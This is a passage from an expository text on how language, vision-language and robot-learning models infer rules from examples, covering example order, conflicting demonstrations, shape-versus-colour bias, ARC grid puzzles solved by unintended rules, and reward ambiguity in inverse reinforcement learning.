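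The order of the examples is an incidental feature that few people would think to vary. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied its effect using pairs of numbers that a straight line divides into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud". When the examples strictly alternated between the classes, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave every new pair the label that came next in the alternation, even if the prompt had already given that pair the other label. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists other incidental features that earlier research had found to sway models, such as which label is most common, which label comes last and which words the model can copy. It then studies the length of the examples, which that research had largely ignored.

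Those examples fit both a rule based on which side of the line an input falls and a rule that alternates the labels, so the model's choice isn't absurd. Someone writing examples by hand may well alternate the classes to keep them balanced. More complicated orders had little or no effect, and shuffling the examples, as Si and colleagues did throughout, removes the problem.

### One example that contradicts the rest

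The examples so far were all correct, but in practice one may contain a mistake. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with a hidden operator, such as plus, and changed one answer to fit a different operator, such as times. Another task used invented words with consistent meanings. They tested four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

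A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still dropped when seven of eight examples were right. When the wrong example turned a correct answer on the sums into an incorrect one, the new answer matched that example's operator in 81 per cent of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B.

A learner that allowed for mistakes would have ignored the one example that didn't match the rest. Suppose plus and times start out equally likely, and each example has a 10 per cent chance of following the wrong rule. Seven examples for plus and one for times then favour plus by $(0.9/0.1)^6$, or about 530,000 to 1.

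Eight counterexamples barely changed text-davinci-002's behavior on final punctuation, but here one wrong example was enough to mislead the models. Prior preferences may explain the difference, since a model can fall back on the familiar task of sorting reviews by sentiment but can infer the hidden operator only from the prompt. Jiao and colleagues found traces of both operators in the networks' middle layers, while confidence in an answer appeared only in late layers. The models had represented the conflicting example as a separate rule and then given it too much weight. All four models were small, so larger ones may cope better.

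### Examples whose rule does not apply

A prompt's examples can also consistently follow a rule that the person may not want applied to the question. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,500 prompts around false theories in physics, history and five other subjects. In one, the user presents a personal theory that the average net force on a moving object equals its mass times its final speed, divided by the time. Three worked examples use this formula. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds.

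The user's formula gives $4 \times 18 / 3 = 24$ newtons. Standard physics uses the change in speed and gives $4 \times (18-12)/3 = 8$ newtons, which Li and colleagues count as correct. Their "reality rate" is the share of correct answers among those that match either result.

| Model | Reality rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.78 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 42.39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.67 |
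| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.56 |

Five of the six models followed the false theory more often than the facts. The table doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which did well at learning rules from text in the ICLWorld tests.

The worked examples had more influence than the user's claims. In a set of untuned Qwen3 models, removing the examples raised the reality rate by an average of 29.83 points, while removing the statement of the theory raised it by 7.53. The largest of these models scored higher than the smallest on ordinary few-shot tasks (72.25 per cent against 44.85) but had a lower reality rate (24.12 against 27.58).

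These answers may not all be mistakes. The examples make the formula clear, but not whether the user wants it applied or corrected, and someone who supplies three answers worked out from a personal theory may well want a fourth. The word "actual" suggests standard physics, but the user has already called the formula's result the actual force. Li and colleagues chose to treat standard physics as the intended answer, so the reality rate measures agreement with that choice. The choice is right for a student checking homework. The safest reply would probably give 8 newtons and mention that the user's formula gives 24.

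Training that rewards a model only for following its examples can lower its reality rate. One such method uses arbitrary symbols as labels, so that the examples are the only guide to the task, and it cut the reality rate of Qwen3-14B from 24.12 to 8.30 per cent. Li and colleagues instead trained the model on matched prompts, where the rule applied to the question in some prompts but not in others. This raised the rate to 36.87 per cent and also improved the score on ordinary few-shot tasks. As with the ambiguous prompts that Tamkin and colleagues used, the model improved when training required it to choose between possible readings of the prompt.

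### What AI developers advise

The companies that sell these models warn customers about the problem but give no measurements. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, recommends three to five examples, varied enough that Claude doesn't pick up "unintended patterns". Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* also warns of "unintended patterns" but recommends always accompanying examples with clear instructions. It adds that too many examples can make a model's answers resemble them too closely.

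OpenAI advises customers to start without examples and add a couple only if that fails. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* favours short prompts that describe the desired outcome in words.

Three to five examples are few if their variety is left to chance. By the formula for AmbiBench, an incidental feature that varies at random has a 1 in 16 chance of still coinciding with the intended one after five examples. If a text has ten such features, the chance at least one still coincides is $1-(15/16)^{10}$, or about 48 per cent. Prompt writers therefore have to vary the features on purpose, as Anthropic recommends, or name the intended one, as Google does. Neither method worked for every feature with text-davinci-002, which suggests using both.

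An example in a prompt can easily introduce an extra feature, as an illustration in Google's guide shows. The first prompt is for extracting a phone's technical specifications, and the answer lists five of them under capitalized headings. The guide then adds one example, about a wifi router, to get lower-case headings. The new answer has them, but it also has a sixth entry, the phone's name, because the router example happened to include the product's name. The guide doesn't mention this change, and a reader can't tell whether anyone wanted it.

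## The same examples as pictures and as words

A vision-language model accepts photographs as well as text, so a person can give it the same example in either form. Allen and colleagues tested whether the form changes the rule a model infers. They photographed geometric toys in ten shapes and four colours, from several angles on a white background. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of Anthropic's Claude either the photographs or phrases such as "a red cube". The photographs were new, so they could not have been in any model's training data.

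### Three tests and one score

In the one-category test, the model gets three examples of an invented category, all with the same colour and shape. For example, after seeing three red cubes called "daxes", the model might have to say whether a blue cube is a dax, and whether a red sphere is. The two-category test is the cue conflict described at the start, in which the model names an object that mixes the features of a "dax" and a "fep".

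The odd-one-out test uses no names. The model gets three to six objects and picks the one that doesn't match the others. A set of five might contain three green cubes, a yellow cube and a green cylinder. A model that picks the cylinder is grouping the objects by shape, and one that picks the yellow cube is grouping them by colour.

Allen and colleagues score all three tests in the same way:

$$\text{score} = p_{\text{shape}} - p_{\text{colour}},$$

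where the two terms are the proportions of generalizations by shape and by colour. The score runs from −1 (always colour) to 1 (always shape). A model that names three quarters of the mixed objects by shape and the rest by colour scores 0.5.

Scores on the one-category test need more careful interpretation because the two proportions come from separate yes-or-no questions and don't have to add up to one. A model that accepts 90 per cent of shape matches and 40 per cent of colour matches scores 0.5, as does one that accepts 50 per cent of shape matches and no colour matches. A model that rejects everything scores zero, the same as one with no preference. Claude and GPT-4o rejected everything in this test when Allen and colleagues varied the word order of the phrases.

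### What the models preferred

Overall, the three models generalized by shape more than by colour, and this tendency was usually stronger with photographs than with phrases. All three followed this pattern in both tests with category names. Across all the tests, the difference between photographs and phrases was statistically significant for each model ($p < 0.001$ for two of them and $p = 0.015$ for the third).

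In the odd-one-out test, Gemini also followed the pattern, but Claude and GPT-4o preferred shape more strongly when they read phrases. Claude's results differed statistically significantly from its results on the other tests ($p = 0.010$), while the difference for GPT-4o could easily be chance ($p = 0.24$).

Even Gemini reversed when a set had only three objects. Allen and colleagues found no obvious reason for this. One difference is that the objects in a set of three are all different (for example, a green cube, a yellow cube and a green cylinder), whereas every larger set has at least two that match in both features. Gemini nearly always picked one of the two objects with a unique feature, so it evidently understood the task.

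Allen and colleagues tested word order with phrases such as "an object that has color red and shape cube" and the same phrase with shape first. All three models favored whichever feature came first, although a weak preference for shape remained on average.

This complicates the main comparison. The phrase "a red cube" names the colour first, so some of the gap between photographs and phrases may come from English word order. Comparing the photographs with an average over both word orders would show how much.

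### Examples that vary

Allen and colleagues also changed how varied the examples were, but only in tests with Gemini. If a red, a blue and a green cube are all called daxes, a learner should be more likely to accept a yellow cube as one too, just as people extended a word to all dogs after seeing it used for different kinds of dogs.

Gemini showed only weak signs of this. It accepted more shape matches when the examples varied in colour than when they varied in shape, with both photographs and phrases. It accepted more colour matches when the examples shared a colour. Otherwise its answers were noisy and inconsistent.

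When the examples varied in both colour and shape, Gemini generalized surprisingly little. A red cube, a blue sphere and a green cone rule out any category that requires one colour or one shape, which leaves mainly broad categories such as "toys like these". Someone who varies the examples to show that anything will do may find that the model accepts very little.

### Mention as evidence of importance

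Allen and colleagues suggest that the models treat a phrase as a listener treats a speaker's choice of words. As noted earlier, a picture shows every feature, while a speaker following the conventions described by the philosopher Paul Grice mentions mainly what is relevant. They add that a speaker also chooses the order of the words, and sometimes begins with the adjective that best distinguishes the object. The models learned from text that people wrote under these conventions, so they may treat a feature as important because it is mentioned, especially if it is mentioned early.

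Bayes' rule shows how this could weaken a preference for shape. A photograph of a red cube leaves the odds between a colour rule and a shape rule where the model's prior put them. Now imagine a speaker who always names the kind of object, but adds its colour 90 per cent of the time when colour matters and 30 per cent of the time when it doesn't. For a listener who hears "a red cube",

$$\frac{P(\text{colour rule}\mid\text{phrase})}{P(\text{shape rule}\mid\text{phrase})} = \frac{0.9}{0.3}\times\frac{P(\text{colour rule})}{P(\text{shape rule})}.$$

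If the prior favoured shape by 4 to 1, the phrase reduces this to 4 to 3.

The calculation assumes that the speaker has to say "cube" anyway. Every phrase in the experiment mentioned both features, so if both mentions were equally optional, neither would be evidence that its feature matters more. The assumption is reasonable for "a red cube", where the shape is the noun, but much less so for "an object that has color red and shape cube", where only the order of the features could suggest that one matters more.

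The word-order results fit the explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that models give extra weight to whatever comes first. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that when a text contradicted an image, vision-language models relied more on the text if it came first. They suggest that the models inherited a position bias from the language models inside them.

A further experiment could separate the two explanations by telling the model that a program wrote the descriptions and chose the order at random. A model that reasons about speakers should then ignore the order, while one that favours early words would still be affected by it.

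The odd-one-out results don't fit this explanation well. The phrase "a red cube" should make colour seem more important there too, but Claude relied more on shape. A model may not treat a list of objects for comparison as someone's description of a category, but that wouldn't explain why phrases and photographs gave different results.

A study of one model suggests that the form of the examples has less effect once the task is clear. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) examined Idefics2, an open model that can learn from text or image examples. On six tasks, both forms led to similar internal representations of the task, although those from images were often noisier. This is compatible with what Allen and colleagues found, because a model could represent "sort by shape" the same way however it arrived at that rule, and still arrive at it more often from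 photographs.

### The shape preference in children

Psychologists found a preference for shape in children long before anyone tested these models. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes an early experiment by Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones. A researcher showed children a wooden object called a "dax", then asked which other objects were daxes. Some had the same shape but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched the dax in size and texture but had another shape. Children applied the name to objects of the same shape, as did adults in later experiments. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* describes a standard task that also includes colour as an alternative to shape.

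*Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* combined 71 studies and confirmed the preference for shape. Results differed greatly between studies ($I^2 = 0.95$, meaning about 95 per cent of the variation was not due to sampling error). The preference did not clearly change with age, and most of the children spoke English. There were strong signs of publication bias, so the published studies may exaggerate the effect.

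Children and models therefore tend to prefer the same feature, but the children saw objects, so their task is comparable only to the models' task with photographs. Allen and colleagues didn't test people on the phrases, so their results don't establish whether people would also shift towards colour when reading "a red cube".

According to *How Specific is the Shape Bias?*, three-year-olds preferred shape when choosing an object of the same kind as well as when extending a new name. With Claude, though, whether photographs strengthened the preference for shape depended on whether the test involved names.

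One explanation of the preference for shape is that many nouns children learn early, such as "ball" and "cup", apply to solid objects of similar shape, so children may expect new nouns to work the same way. A vision-language model could learn the same regularity from captions, though the experiment doesn't test this. Machines don't always favour shape, since most agents in the yellow-gem maze appeared to go by colour.

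### Do models use the example pictures?

A comparison of photographs with phrases is informative only if the models use the photographs. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) tested this on seven open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to caption a picture after seeing other pictures with captions. Software chose example pictures similar to the one being captioned. In one version, dos Santos and colleagues replaced the example pictures with black rectangles and kept the captions.

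Most of the models did about as well with the black rectangles as with the original pictures, and two did better on two of the three sets of test pictures. With no images in the examples, some models improved, but the untuned Idefics2 got much worse, probably because it had learned from documents in which images and text alternate. It needed an image in each example, though what the image showed hardly mattered.

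A model can easily ignore the example pictures when the task is captioning. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes tasks that are clear without examples, such as captioning, from tasks that only the examples define. A model that can already describe a picture needs the examples mainly for the style of the caption, which it can learn from the example captions alone. Those captions also describe similar scenes, so the model can copy useful phrases from them.

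If the pictures in the experiment by Allen and colleagues were blacked out, a black rectangle called a "dax" would give the models no information about colour or shape. Their scores should then average about zero. The photographs instead produced a preference for shape, so the models must have used them. The captioning result gives reason to doubt that models use every example picture, but it doesn't undermine this experiment.

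Larger models also use example pictures when these correct a mistaken expectation. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures edited to show things like a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Models often gave the usual answer, such as two legs, instead of what the picture showed. Sixteen examples with correct answers raised the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by 27.2 percentage points on edited pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on edited pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones.

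The examples helped less when the model lacked the underlying skill. For instance, they didn't reliably help models count 8 to 16 simple shapes. Small models seemed to make little use of what the examples contained, since shuffling the labels hardly affected their performance. This agrees with what dos Santos and colleagues found in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

A small model may use example pictures more when nothing else indicates the task. *Watch and Learn: Teaching Visual In-Context Learning by Removing Textual Shortcuts* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with an instruction that gave no hint of the rule. On five tasks, shuffling which example picture went with which answer lowered the model's accuracy by 19.8 percentage points with two examples and 30.5 with four.

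It still learned much better from words. The table shows its average accuracy on two of the tasks.

| Form of the examples | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Text containing the relevant facts | 99.8 |
| Pictures, which the model first described in words | 99.8 |
| Pictures, with an instruction that hinted at the task | 78.3 |
| Pictures, with an instruction that gave no hint | 44.8 |

The model could read the pictures and infer the rules from text, but it often failed to infer a rule directly from pictures. Shabtay and colleagues trained it on 23,578 sets of picture examples without stating the rules in words. Its accuracy on the five tasks, when given four examples, rose from 66.6 to 88.6 per cent. When the same training data also stated the rules, accuracy reached only 78.9 per cent, apparently because the model learned to rely on the stated rules.

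Asking a model to describe the pictures first is an easy remedy when the relevant facts are obvious, as in these two tasks. When the examples are ambiguous, the description may influence which rule the model infers. For example, "a red cube" leaves out the toy's size and the camera angle, and puts colour before shape. A user can check for this influence by asking for the descriptions again with shape first and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

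## Grid puzzles: right answers from unintended rules

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had to work out an agent's rule from its choices. Grid puzzles allow a more direct check, because a solver can write down the rule along with the answer. The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, with no instructions. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

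A grid has up to 30 cells a side, and each cell is one of ten colours. People see the colours, but models usually get text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stands for each colour, such as 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red. An answer counts as correct only if every cell matches.

Many rules fit a few pairs of grids, so the puzzles depend on solver and designer having similar expectations. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) explains that Chollet assumed only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early. This knowledge covers objects, small numbers, and basic geometry such as lines, symmetry and containment. Solvers should also prefer a simple combination of these ideas to a complicated one.

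A correct answer to one ARC puzzle is weak evidence that the solver understands the concept behind the puzzle. Moskvichev and colleagues therefore wrote ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles organized around 16 concepts, such as "above and below" and "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tests.

### Remove the top and bottom objects

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave these tests to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce both the finished grid and its rule in words. The team sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule captures the designer's idea, an unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and a wrong rule fails on at least one example. Four people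 independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs agreed on 84.8 per cent of them on average.

In one puzzle, the designer's rule was to remove the top object and the bottom object. A human participant and Claude both wrote almost exactly that. Gemini sorted the shapes by their number of cells, smallest first, broke ties by the digit that stood for the colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example but produced a wrong answer. o3's rule was to remove every shape of the smallest size, which didn't fit all the examples.

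The following invented puzzle shows how Gemini's rule can fit an example and then fail.

| Shape | Example | New grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 cells, blue (1) | 4 cells, cyan (8) |
| Second | 4 cells, green (3) | 4 cells, blue (1) |
| Third | 6 cells, yellow (4) | 4 cells, red (2) |
| Bottom | 4 cells, red (2) | 4 cells, green (3) |

In the example, three shapes tie for smallest, and blue and red come before green in digit order. Gemini's rule removes blue and red, which are also the top and bottom shapes. o3's rule would remove the green shape too, so it doesn't fit the example. In the new grid, Gemini's rule removes the second and third shapes, the two it should have kept.

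Nobody looking at the coloured grids could see that blue comes before red. The model had found a candidate rule that a person wouldn't consider, as had the game agents that relied on the green channel.

An unintended rule can also produce the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to return the second smallest of the digits that appear least often. In the row 2, 5, 8, the middle digit and the second smallest are both 5, but in the row 5, 2, 8, the middle digit is 2 and the second smallest is 5. Both rules gave the same answer on the actual test, so Claude scored a point.

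### How often the rule was the intended one

On text grids, o3 answered 77.1 per cent of the tests correctly, compared with 73.0 per cent for people on their first try. The comparison of rules uses a second set of runs, in which the models could also write and run Python code. In those runs, o3 scored 75.6 per cent. The table shows, in per cent, which rules accompanied the correct answers.

| Solver | Tests answered correctly | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
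|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. Without Python, o3's share was about 32 per cent.

More than half of o3's wrong answers (52.1 per cent) also came with an unintended rule that fitted every example, and another 9.4 per cent came with the intended rule. In counts converted from the percentages, o3 got 264 of 275 tests right (96 per cent) when it stated an intended rule, and 76 of 137 (55 per cent) when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's rates were almost the same. o3's grids matched its stated rules in 98.1 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues could check, so few of its failures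 were slips in drawing the grid.

Some unintended rules pass several tests. In the puzzles for one concept, shapes overlap like sheets of paper, and the solver has to find the one at the bottom. For one such puzzle, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works for a solid shape under other solid shapes, because covering part of a shape leaves fewer of its cells visible. The rule worked on all the examples and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail if a thin, sparse shape lay on top. For this concept, 71 per cent of the models' rules that fitted the examples were unintended, the highest share for any concept. The average across all concepts was 30 per cent.

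### How far the comparison with people holds

The people in this comparison had taken part in the original ConceptARC study, where they saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have used the order of the digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take the same shortcuts if they had to read digits, which nobody has tested. They argue that a high score on text grids doesn't show that a model reasons with the concepts the puzzles were designed to test.

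The human rules are also incomplete. Moskvichev and colleagues asked people for their rule only after a correct answer, so it isn't known how often wrong answers came from a rule that fitted the examples. Nearly 19 per cent of the rules they asked for were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended or wrong, the human share of such rules would rise from 7 to 26 per cent, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the gap between people and models could still be considerably smaller than it looks.

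Different people can infer the same unintended rule. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave up to 75 ARC puzzles to 220 people online. Participants solved an average of 80.1 per cent of them within three attempts, but on some puzzles many people submitted the same wrong grid. In one puzzle about completing a rotating pattern, 54 people got the answer right on their first attempt, but three wrong answers were together more common than the right one. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the examples in such puzzles also support another generalization. They describe the biases behind these errors as "not flaws" but a condition of learning quickly.

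The models' stated rules are also limited as evidence, because a rule that matches the grid may still be an explanation the model generated afterwards. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the tests three times, each model's rules fell into the same class all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. The totals barely changed between runs, so the figures are a much more reliable guide to how often a model uses unintended rules than to how it will treat a particular puzzle.

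To see how much models depend on the digits, Beger and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on ARC puzzles that were unchanged except that each digit was replaced with a symbol such as "?" or "&". Over two runs, its accuracy fell from 77.2 and 80.8 per cent with digits to 63.2 and 67.1 per cent with symbols. They conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits and may have been using their numerical properties. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because a grid of punctuation marks is harder for a language model to read.

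### The right rule with the wrong grid

The models scored much lower when they saw the puzzles as images. All three answered less than 6 per cent of the tests correctly without Python, while o3 reached 29.2 per cent with Python, which let it use image-processing software.

When the grids were shown as images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0 per cent of the tests, but about half of those came with a wrong grid. Gemini stated the intended rule in 23.5 per cent of tests and answered 5.8 per cent correctly, while Claude stated it in 14.4 per cent and answered 6.9 per cent correctly. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put shapes slightly out of place or mixed up colours. Scores based only on the answers would therefore underestimate how well the models had inferred the task, whereas on text grids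 they overestimate it.

The previous chapter's experiments with toys found that photographs and phrases can lead a model to different rules. In the grid puzzles, the format made little difference: of the rules that fitted the examples, 27 per cent were unintended with images and 30 per cent with text. The digits in the text version therefore can't be the only source of the problem, though a model that misreads an image may produce a rule that only looks like a shortcut.

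### Ten tests for each puzzle

More test grids make it harder for an unintended rule to pass unnoticed. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduced ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles with three examples and ten tests each. A program builds each puzzle by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. The layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red markers in and around it. Selecting the markers inside and turning them green makes a puzzle about "inside and outside", while selecting objects above another object instead makes one about "above and below".

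The best open-weight model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.5 per cent. It solved at least one test in 93.2 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2 per cent. If a model either found the right rule or failed completely, and never made a slip, it would solve all ten tests in 63.5 per cent of the puzzles. If its success on each test were independent of the others, it would solve all ten in only about

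$$0.635^{10} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1 per cent. The real figure lies between these. The model often had something that worked on part of the test set, which could be an unintended rule that agrees with the intended one on some grids, or the right rule with occasional mistakes in applying it. Mondorf and colleagues didn't classify stated rules, so their results don't separate the two. Qwen also did much worse on counting (33.3 per cent) than on finding the centre (83.3 per cent), which suggests that ability matters as well as ambiguity.

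Mondorf and colleagues reviewed the puzzles by hand and found that in 6.2 per cent of them, the rule changed between examples or the examples left it ambiguous. They corrected these puzzles before testing any models. The figure leaves out any ambiguities that the reviewers missed. A reviewer who sees colours instead of digits, for example, won't notice that the removed shapes always have the lowest digits.

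A small network with about 18 million parameters, trained on the puzzles from scratch, did much better with more examples. Trained on three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten tests in 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples it did so in 58.3 per cent, more than any of the large models, though they were given only three. The extra examples probably helped so much because the program that generated them varied the layout each time.

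### What newer models can do

The strongest models now solve most of these puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original corpus, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Smaller teams have also improved quickly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the organization's annual competition scored 91.25 per cent on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03 per cent the year before.

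These scores count every correct grid, whether or not the model used the intended rule. Beger and colleagues classified the rules of models from 2025, and a newer model may well infer the intended rule more often. A model that scores 95.8 per cent is unlikely to rely often on unintended rules that are right only about half the time. It could still use unintended rules that pass nearly every test, like Claude's rule for overlapping shapes.

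Solving puzzles is also different from understanding what a person wants. Mowshowitz writes that Astra finds it extremely hard to work out what a user wanted it to do, though this is a reviewer's impression rather than a measurement. A model could plausibly be good at one and bad at the other. An ARC puzzle has one answer that its designer has checked, and everything in it is there for the solver to use, whereas a colleague's request has no single checked answer and can include irrelevant details.

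One way to look behind the score is to make a model use its rule in several ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, had five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, do five things with each of the 400 ARC training puzzles:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it;
- invent a new pair;
- repair a faulty pair;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

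The models produced the correct test grid for 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles but passed all five of these tests for only 21 to 58 per cent. Some of the drop is expected, because a model with an 85 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time if the results were independent. But the models also often contradicted their own rule, even after writing a correct program for it, so a model that states a rule correctly may still not follow it on the next grid.

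### Is a rule that fits every example a mistake?

Gemini's rule for the top and bottom objects fit all the examples. Beger and colleagues say they don't consider such rules incorrect, only different from the intended ones. This distinction seems right. Anyone could have shown that o3's rule contradicted the examples without knowing what the designer meant, but calling Gemini's rule a mistake requires something besides the examples.

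ARC's preference for simple rules might favour "remove the top and bottom objects", which is much shorter than a sorting procedure with a tie-break. But simplicity depends on what the solver treats as basic. A person sees objects at once and would need a key to find the order of the colours. A model that receives rows of digits has to assemble objects from neighbouring cells, but it can easily express "the second smallest value". For such a model, Claude's rule for the middle colour may not be especially complicated.

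The likelihoods also don't favor one rule over the other, because both rules turn every starting grid into the right finished grid. The preference for narrow rules that people show in the number game therefore doesn't distinguish between them, and the choice depends on the prior.

A better argument for the intended rule is based on what the designer would have noticed. A designer teaching "remove the first two shapes by size and colour code" would probably have seen that these shapes were always at the top and bottom, and moved one of them. One teaching "top and bottom" was looking at colours and had no reason to check the digits. Suppose the first designer would leave the coincidence in place one time in five, and the second would always leave it. The examples are then five times as likely if the rule is "top and bottom", even though both rules fit them perfectly. A solver can use this evidence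 if it takes into account that a person made the puzzle for other people. Ignoring the evidence isn't an error of logic, but it leads to a poor guess about the designer.

People are evidently good at guessing the intended rule. For 476 of the 480 ConceptARC tests, at least one person who answered correctly also stated that rule. The examples are enough for solvers who see the grid as the designer does.

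Sometimes even the designer's rule doesn't determine the right output for a new grid. In one ARC puzzle, every grid is three cells wide and has one grey cell in each row. The grey cell's position (left, middle or right) determines the colour of the whole row. The examples don't show what to do with a wider grid, such as one nine cells wide. Other researchers had written two programs that generate new versions of this puzzle. One keeps to three-by-three grids, and the other divides wider grids into three regions and colours each row by the region that contains the grey cell. Both are consistent with the examples. Beger, Yi and Mitchell preferred the narrower version because a solver would have little reason to infer the other. They judge correctness against a chosen rule, and they acknowledge that a pair of grids they mark as faulty may fit some other rule that explains the examples.

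Whether an unintended rule does harm depends on the cases it must cover. In scientific data, a pattern that no person would have thought of may be what the researcher wants, and Beger and colleagues give protein sequences as an example. But if someone wants a model to continue a job the way they would have done it, a rule that relies on arbitrary codes will eventually give an answer they can't explain.

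A tester can easily check whether a model's rule depends on the digits used to encode colours by assigning the digits to the colours in a different order, giving the model the same puzzle again and translating its answer back into colours. A model that removes the top and bottom objects will produce the same picture under any order. One that breaks ties by digit will remove different shapes when the order changes, or will have to find another rule because the old one no longer fits the examples.

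## Adding a sentence to a demonstration

Someone teaching a robot by demonstration can usually add a few words, whereas a solver of grid puzzles gets only examples. Demonstrations and sentences tend to be ambiguous about different things. A person who carries a cup across a table shows the route, the height and the speed, and "stay away from the laptop" explains why the route bends. How much the words help depends on how the robot combines them with the demonstration, and on whether using them ever improved its performance in training.

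### Inferring a reward from a path

Behavioural cloning copies a person's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make those actions sensible, and the robot then plans its own path to score well on it. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use the standard model, in which a person takes path $\tau$ with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward $R(\tau)$:

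$$P(\tau \mid R) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp R(\tau')}.$$

The sum runs over all the paths the person could have taken. A path worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely, so the model allows for clumsy demonstrations. Training adjusts $R$ to maximize the probability of the demonstrated paths.

Many rewards can explain the same demonstration equally well. In a made-up example, a person carries coffee along the near edge of a table while a laptop sits at the far edge. Later, someone moves the laptop to the near edge.

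| Route | Extra length | Closeness to laptop in the demonstration | Closeness after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near edge (shown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Far edge | 2 | 2 | 0 |

One candidate reward depends only on length, subtracting 2 points per unit. Another subtracts 0.5 points per unit of length and 1.5 per unit of closeness to the laptop. In the original layout, both give the three routes 0, −2 and −4 points, and so give the demonstrated route a probability of 87 per cent. Repeating the demonstration a hundred times would not distinguish the two. After the move, the first reward still gives a probability of 87 per cent to the near edge, which takes the coffee right past the laptop. Under the second, the near edge drops to 9 per cent and the far edge rises to 67 per cent.

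Some ambiguity would remain even if the robot knew exactly how likely the person was to take every action in every situation. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the full set of rewards that fit such a policy $\pi$. Leaving out the time index, they are

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ discounts the future and $\nu$ can be any function at all. Each choice of $\nu$ adds an amount when the robot leaves a state and subtracts a discounted amount for the state it enters. Over a whole path these cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting point.

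This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a robot that only needs the best policy can use any reward with the same best policies as the true one. The two coffee rewards have the same best policies until the laptop moves. To tell them apart, the robot needs a demonstration in another layout or a different kind of evidence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that different sources of data can provide complementary information about a reward, and a sentence is an obvious source to add.

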